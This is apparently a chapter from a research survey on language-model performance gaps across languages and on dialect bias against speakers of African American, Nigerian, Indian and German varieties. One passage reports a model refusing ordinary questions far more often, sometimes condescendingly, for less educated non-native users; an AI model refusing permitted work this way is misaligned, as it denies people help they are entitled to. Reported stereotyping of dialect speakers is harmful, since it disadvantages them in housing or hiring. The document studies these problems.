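Anthropic's developer documentation provides some of the clearest evidence of progress. In October 2025, it listed scores for several versions of Claude on a professionally translated MMLU, each as a percentage of the same model's English score.

| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Sonnet 3.5 v2 | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6 | 96.9 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
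| Hindi | 80.1 | 89.3 | 94.2 | 95.8 | 96.7 |
| Bengali | 72.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Swahili | 64.7 | 83.9 | 89.2 | 87.1 | 89.5 |
| Yoruba | 46.1 | 64.9 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 78.9 |

From the first column to the last, the Yoruba score rose from 46.1% of the English score to 78.9%, and the Swahili score from 64.7% to 89.5%. But Haiku is Anthropic's smallest kind of model and Opus was its largest, so these rises combine the effects of model size and release date. The Sonnet models are a fairer comparison. Yoruba gained about 12 points between Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7. Between 3.7 and 4, it gained nothing and Swahili fell slightly.

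The scores in Anthropic's February 2026 system card suggest that progress then resumed. Sonnet 4.5's Yoruba score was 79% of its English score, and Sonnet 4.6's was 86%. The card used a different set of MMLU translations, so these scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.

*M-GATE* shows a similar trend in translation. Between the oldest and newest models, the average score for the ten lowest-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the nine high-resource languages other than English rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in the low-resource group. *M-GATE* notes that high-resource languages had little room to improve, which explains part of the narrowing of the gap.

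### Why a better model can have a larger gap

The raw accuracy gap between English and other languages can mislead when models' English scores differ. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on three multilingual tests. On one test, the gap was 2.7 points for Google's Gemma 3 1B and 6.4 points for the larger 27B version. The smaller model got few questions right in English, so its score had little room to fall in other languages.

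The researchers therefore measured how much of a model's English ability carries over. They asked each question ten times in each language. If $s_i$ is the share of correct answers to question $i$ in the source language (usually English), and $t_i$ is the average share in the other languages, their score is the slope of the best-fitting line through zero:

$$m=\frac{\sum_i s_i t_i}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

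When $m$ is 1, ability carries over fully. When $m$ is 0.8, a question that the model always gets right in English is answered correctly about 80% of the time in other languages. For Gemma 3, $m$ rose with model size, from 0.58 to 0.77.

The median score rose from 0.90 for the older models to 0.97 for the newer ones on a corrected version of the school maths test MGSM, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice exam in 29 languages. The researchers call both tests nearly solved, but warn that newer models may have seen the questions during training.

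The third test, ECLeKTic, showed no such progress. It takes facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language and tests models on them in other languages. Average carry-over was 0.79 between languages that share a script and 0.62 between those that don't, while script made little difference on the other two tests. Models seem to have improved at reasoning in many languages but not at recalling in one language a fact they learned in another.

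### Closing gaps and saturated tests

This evidence may mean that the gap is closing, or that multiple-choice tests have become too easy to show it. On one such test, Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, the top three models averaged between 92.2% and 93.2% across languages, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

Yoruba still lags on tests of this kind. In *Multilingual Q&A*, the software company Interfaze reports that its model scored 83.9% in Yoruba and about 90% to 93% in the other 13 languages. This result is self-reported, but Anthropic's results show the same pattern. A small gap in accuracy can also mean a large difference in error rates. In the February system card, Sonnet 4.6 got 7.1% of questions wrong in English and 19.7% wrong in Yoruba, nearly three times as many.

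The gap also depends on the model. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages and compared six higher-resource languages with Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five proprietary models had gaps of 1.9 to 5.5 points. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the other models, had a gap of 21.7 points. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers to protect patients' privacy could therefore face a much larger gap than the best published results suggest.

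Gaps are generally wider on tasks that need more than a choice between options. In tests by Caciolai and colleagues, agents scored 9 to 18 points lower outside English, although translation faults caused some of that gap. Bajpai and colleagues expect large gaps on such tasks because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time in English and 93% of the time in another language, and errors on different steps are independent, it will get all ten steps of a task right 74% of the time in English and 48% in the other language.

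The tests also differ in the languages they cover. Most of the nearly solved tests cover languages with at least moderate resources, while the largest gaps in the August studies were in languages such as Fon, Quechua and Fijian. The progress is not only due to multiple-choice questions, since *M-GATE*'s translation task is open-ended and still shows rapid improvement. Most plausibly, the gap is now small for short tasks in languages such as Hindi, shrinking but still clear in Yoruba, and still very large in the languages with the least text.

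A more direct test would give the newest models the same questions with and without answer options, in languages from Spanish to Fon. If the gap in Yoruba were small with options and large without them, multiple-choice scores would be understating it. None of these studies made that comparison or included the flagship models released in November 2026.

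## How models respond to and judge speakers of different varieties

A model can answer equally well in every variety of a language and still treat the speakers differently. Suppose two people each use a chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord, one writing in Standard American English and the other in African American English (AAE). The chatbot may leave the Standard American English letter alone and rewrite the AAE letter until it no longer sounds like its writer. If the landlord uses a model to screen tenants, that model may rate the AAE speaker as less reliable. Accuracy scores don't measure either problem. They also don't show whether a model refuses some users more often, because a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer.

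### Matched-guise probing

In the 1960s, sociolinguists began to measure attitudes to accents with the matched-guise technique. They played recordings of a speaker saying the same thing in different accents and asked listeners to describe the speaker. Researchers later applied a similar idea to housing in telephone experiments. One of the two computer scientists interviewed in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026) describes tests in which researchers called US landlords about advertised flats. Landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings and less information, often before asking about their income.

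Valentin Hofmann, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Dan Jurafsky and Sharese King adapted the technique to language models in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In matched-guise probing, the model receives a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] is", with the tweet in either AAE or Standard English. The researchers compare how probable the model finds each trait word after the two versions. For a trait $x$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the association with AAE is

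$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid \text{AAE}_i)}{P(x\mid \text{Standard}_i)} .$$

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after an AAE tweet and 0.2% after its Standard version, that pair contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the average. A positive average means the model associates the word with AAE. The prompt never mentions race, so the method can detect a bias that direct questions would not reveal.

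Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* describes tests of models from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The models associated African American English (AAE) with words such as "dirty" and "lazy". In hypothetical cases, they were also more likely to give AAE speakers less prestigious jobs and to convict them of crimes. When asked directly about African Americans, the models gave much more positive descriptions. UChicago News' *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human oversight had curbed overt racism but had not reduced the dialect bias. An evaluator who asked only direct questions about race would therefore have missed the dialect bias.

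### Comparing two speakers side by side

Hofmann and colleagues showed the models one text at a time, but an employer using a model to rank applicants may show it several at once. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested both arrangements, using 2,019 AAE tweets that crowd workers had rewritten in Standard English. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness.

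The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's $d$, which here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

$$d=\frac{\bar D}{s_D} .$$

If Standard tweets score 0.3 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, $d$ is 0.6. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With 2,019 pairs, even a $d$ of about 0.04 is statistically significant, so effect size is more informative than significance.

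When the models rated tweets one at a time, all three favoured Standard English on nearly every trait. The effect size ($d$) was about 0.59 to 0.69 for articulateness but below 0.2 for determination. Rating the two versions of a tweet side by side generally increased the effects, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. The average absolute difference between the paired ratings also grew, so the larger $d$ values did not come only from more consistent ratings. An audit that scores applicants' texts separately could therefore underestimate the bias of a system that ranks them together.

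Kondapally and colleagues found smaller side-by-side effects in other versions of Llama than in Llama-3.1-8B, and comparison did not consistently increase the bias in those versions.

Like ReDial, the study doesn't control for formality. A crowd worker's rewrite may be tidier as well as more standard, which could explain why models rated it as more sophisticated. Placing any two texts side by side might also exaggerate the difference between them. Comparing a casual and a formal version of the same Standard English tweet would show how much of the effect remains without a change of dialect. Formality is a less convincing explanation for the lower intelligence ratings, since a casual tweet is poor evidence of low intelligence.

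### Race, prestige and dialect labels

AAE and Standard American English differ both in the race people associate with them and in prestige, so comparing them cannot show which difference a model responds to. Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison. People associate both with Black speakers, but Nigerian Standard English has more prestige. A model should therefore treat the two Nigerian varieties similarly if race alone drives its judgements, and favour the standard one if prestige matters.

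Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in four language varieties. They measured how strongly ten open models associated each writer with words such as "trustworthy" and "shady" when judging a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. The models associated different varieties with different stereotypes.

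The study produced more than half a million scores, but they are far from independent. Each of the 31,200 combinations of sentence, model and housing context was scored about 16 times, and the sentences come from only 260 groups. Orji argues that any difference in scores must come from the dialect because the versions have the same meaning. This holds only if the versions also match in formality and the models understand them equally well. The second condition is doubtful for Nigerian Pidgin because models have been trained on much less of it.

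Models show similar bias against dialects that are not associated with race. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested varieties such as Bavarian, which Germans have historically associated with rural life. Every model in the study linked the dialects to negative adjectives, and the bias also affected decisions about the speakers. Telling a model outright that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than giving it text in the dialect did.

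Kondapally and colleagues also found that when DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini compared tweets side by side, naming the dialects increased the differences. The earlier finding that models speak well of African Americans when asked directly came from questions that named a racial group rather than a dialect. The results may differ because developers trained models to avoid negative statements about races but not about dialects.

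Accents can have a similar effect in speech. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports a University of Washington study in which Google and OpenAI models rated interviews and tests. The models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers, even though everyone read the same script. Differences in content therefore can't explain the gap, but differences in fluency or recording quality might.

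### Replacing the user's variety

Many people ask chatbots to improve their writing, and the edits can remove features of their dialect. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study by Satyam Kumar Navneet, Joydeep Chandra and Yong Zhang of how models process Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed an average of 10.3% of the features that mark each variety, such as idioms and polite formulas. The rate was 20.5% for Mistral-7B and 3.5% for Qwen3-8B.

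The study concludes that the models preserved the writer's meaning but not the writer's voice. However, the average similarity in meaning was 0.748, where 1 is identical, so the models may also have changed some of the meaning. Measuring rewritten Standard English in the same way would show whether 0.748 is normal for this kind of task.

Models may also treat features of a local variety as mistakes. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba found that GPT-4 gave news texts in Nigerian English lower scores for professionalism and described some of their features as errors. He used only four pairs of texts, so the study shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

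*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is the largest of these tests on real AAE. Its dataset, REAL-AAE, contains 17,479 tweets that earlier researchers had identified as AAE from users' locations and social networks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard English and then back into AAE. Three AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the results.

The researchers split the tweets into an opening and a continuation and asked six open models which of two continuations fitted better. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The table shows how often each model chose the AAE continuation from 2,000 test pairs.

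| Model | After a Standard English opening | After an AAE opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 24.5% | 43.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.4% | 41.3% |
| Phi-4 | 10.9% | 39.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 11.4% | 29.5% |

All six models chose the Standard continuation more than half the time, even after an AAE opening. The dialect of the opening still affected their choices. Phi-4, for example, was nearly four times as likely to choose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening as after a Standard one.

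The figures for some models are unstable. In the study's main audit, Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation after an AAE opening 63.4% of the time, about 20 points more than in the table. Sampling error on 2,000 pairs is about 1 point, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

The researchers also measured the probability that each model gave to the continuations, without asking it to choose. All six found the Standard continuation more probable after either kind of opening. To see what this measures, let $r$ be the general advantage of the Standard continuation in log probability, and $a$ the advantage that a continuation gains from matching the dialect of the opening. The Standard continuation then leads by $r+a$ after a Standard opening and by $r-a$ after an AAE one. The study's summary score adds the two leads:

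$$(r+a)+(r-a)=2r .$$

The effect of the opening cancels out, so a model that adapts strongly to the user's dialect gets the same score as one that ignores it, if both have the same general preference for the Standard text.

That general preference may partly reflect how the texts were written. Gemini wrote the Standard continuations, while people wrote the AAE ones, with the irregular spelling of real tweets. Text written by one model tends to be easy for other models to predict. Comparing the Standard continuations with Gemini's AAE translations would remove this difference in authorship. Still, the preference was strongest for sentences with AAE grammar such as "ain't nobody", which suggests that dialect also plays a part.

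### A consistency measure that can hide instability

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* also asked the models to label each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. Its basic measure is dialect group invariance (DGI), the share of tweets that a model labels the same way in AAE and Standard English. The measure comes from *Dialectic Preference Bias in Large Language Models*, by Hassan, Khattak and Seyyed-Kalantari.

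A label might change because the translation altered the meaning. To reduce this problem, the researchers introduced conditional DGI (cDGI), which keeps only tweets whose label stays the same when Gemini translates them into Standard English and back into AAE. If $y$ is the model's label,

$$\text{cDGI}=P\big(y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{Standard}}\;\big|\;y_{\text{AAE}}=y_{\text{back}}\big) .$$

The study also kept only tweets whose back-translation sounded natural to the AAE speakers. It reports how often all three labels agreed, and dividing that figure by cDGI gives a rough estimate of the share of tweets with stable labels.

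| Model | DGI (all tweets) | cDGI (stable tweets) | Estimated share stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.9% | 86.6% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 81.4% | 82.7% | 95% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.5% | 81.5% | 92% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 78.0% | 79.2% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.1% | 58.3% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.8% | 52.5% | 53% |

The restriction removes few tweets for four of the models and hardly changes their results, but it removes nearly half for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama. Faulty translations are unlikely to be the main reason, because every model received the same translations and Gemma's label stayed the same 97% of the time. Most of the discarded tweets are therefore probably ones that DeepSeek-R1 or Llama labelled differently across two AAE versions of the same message. That inconsistency would affect AAE speakers whose posts pass through such a model, but cDGI does not count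 it.

The cDGI measure can understate how unreliable a model is for AAE speakers. It can also overstate how much of the problem comes from dialect, because the study had no Standard English paraphrases as a control. Evaluators should add that control and publish both measures, along with the share of items removed.

Consistency also differs from accuracy. A model that called every tweet neutral would score 100% on both measures.

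### Recognising AAE and writing it

De Timmerman and colleagues took their 100 stretches of AAE conversation from transcripts of recorded interviews, using only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker. They tested GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the latter with and without reasoning.

The first task was to detect five grammatical features, including the habitual *be*. Gemini with reasoning had the highest F1 score, 0.91, when it used instructions it had written itself. Without reasoning it scored 0.69, and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.65. The weaker configurations found most of the features but also reported many that weren't there.

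In the second task, the models read five turns of a conversation and a summary of what one speaker said next, then continued the conversation as that speaker. The instructions did not mention dialect. The researchers generated 50 continuations per conversation for each configuration and used a separate classifier to look for the same five features. The classifier found at least one feature in 7.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's turns, 7.1% of Gemini's without reasoning and 5.0% of Gemini's with reasoning, compared with 14% of the speakers' real turns.

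The configuration that recognised AAE best therefore used it least. But the human figure comes from only 100 turns, with a 95% interval of about 8.5% to 22%, so people might use these features only slightly more often than the models. The ratings of how natural the continuations sounded are weaker evidence because they came from one linguist, with no AAE speakers involved, and the longer turn won 72% of the comparisons, excluding ties.

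Whether a low rate of African American English (AAE) is a fault depends on whose words the model is writing. If a user asks for help with a message, replacing AAE with Standard English changes how that user sounds. If the chatbot is replying as itself, the user may prefer Standard English. De Timmerman and colleagues cite research in which AAE speakers rated chatbots less favourably the more AAE features the chatbots used.

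Models asked directly to write in African American English (AAE) can imitate it poorly. For *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) had three models write tweets in AAE. The habitual *be* appeared in 44 of every 10,000 sentences in real tweets, compared with 36 in Gemma 2's tweets and 4 in Llama 3's.

The researchers also asked the models to tell the life story of an African American from a particular city. The stories often featured poverty, violent neighbourhoods, absent fathers and basketball as an escape. The researchers did not ask for the life story of a white American from the same city, so the study cannot show how much the stated race changed the plot. It is still worth reading samples of a model's output, because a count of grammatical features would miss these repeated themes.

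### Users who describe themselves

A model can also respond to what users say about themselves. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before questions from two benchmarks, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, and found lower accuracy for users with less education or weaker English. Claude refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% without a biography, and some of its refusals were condescending.

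The questions and answer keys were the same for every user, so differences in difficulty cannot explain these results. However, the biographies were more explicit than what most people tell a chatbot, and all three models are now old. The design would be easy to repeat with current models, especially those that remember personal details from earlier conversations. Evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

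Safety training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests, also transfers unevenly from one language to another.

### An audit of election answers

Audits of public chatbots test something closer to what people use than laboratory tests do, since laboratory tests usually fix the prompt and remove tools such as web search. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six companies' default consumer models in English and Spanish. The audit was for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation.

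For each state, ISD used the same 15 questions a voter might ask about when, where and how to vote, and added five about that state's past controversies or disputed claims. It reports 400 answers per model and 2,400 in total. If each question was asked once in each language, the test covered ten states and produced 200 answers per model in each language.

The models did worse in Spanish. ISD suggests a shortage of Spanish sources may be one reason. That would fit the benchmark results, where Spanish scores are nearly as high as English ones, since a model can process a question about postal voting well in Spanish and still find little local information in that language.

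The sample is large enough to show a broad problem but not to rank the six models precisely. Suppose a model answers 80% of the English questions correctly. If the English and Spanish answers are treated as separate samples, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a Spanish score about 12 points lower. Asking the same questions in both languages makes smaller gaps easier to detect, but repeating the 15 voting questions across states makes the answers less independent.

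Advocacy groups choose questions where they expect failures, and here a quarter of the prompts concerned controversies or disputed claims. An overall failure rate would therefore not show how often ordinary voters get bad answers. The 15 practical questions are a better guide, although they are not a random sample from real conversations. Such an audit can establish that a public product answers important questions wrongly, and that it answers the same question worse in another language. Other researchers can check those findings if the group publishes every prompt, answer and grade.

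The results can also go out of date within weeks. On October 20, OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now included, across languages, voting information from Democracy Works, which compiles it with state and local officials. Repeating the audit's practical questions in English and Spanish would show whether this narrowed the gap.
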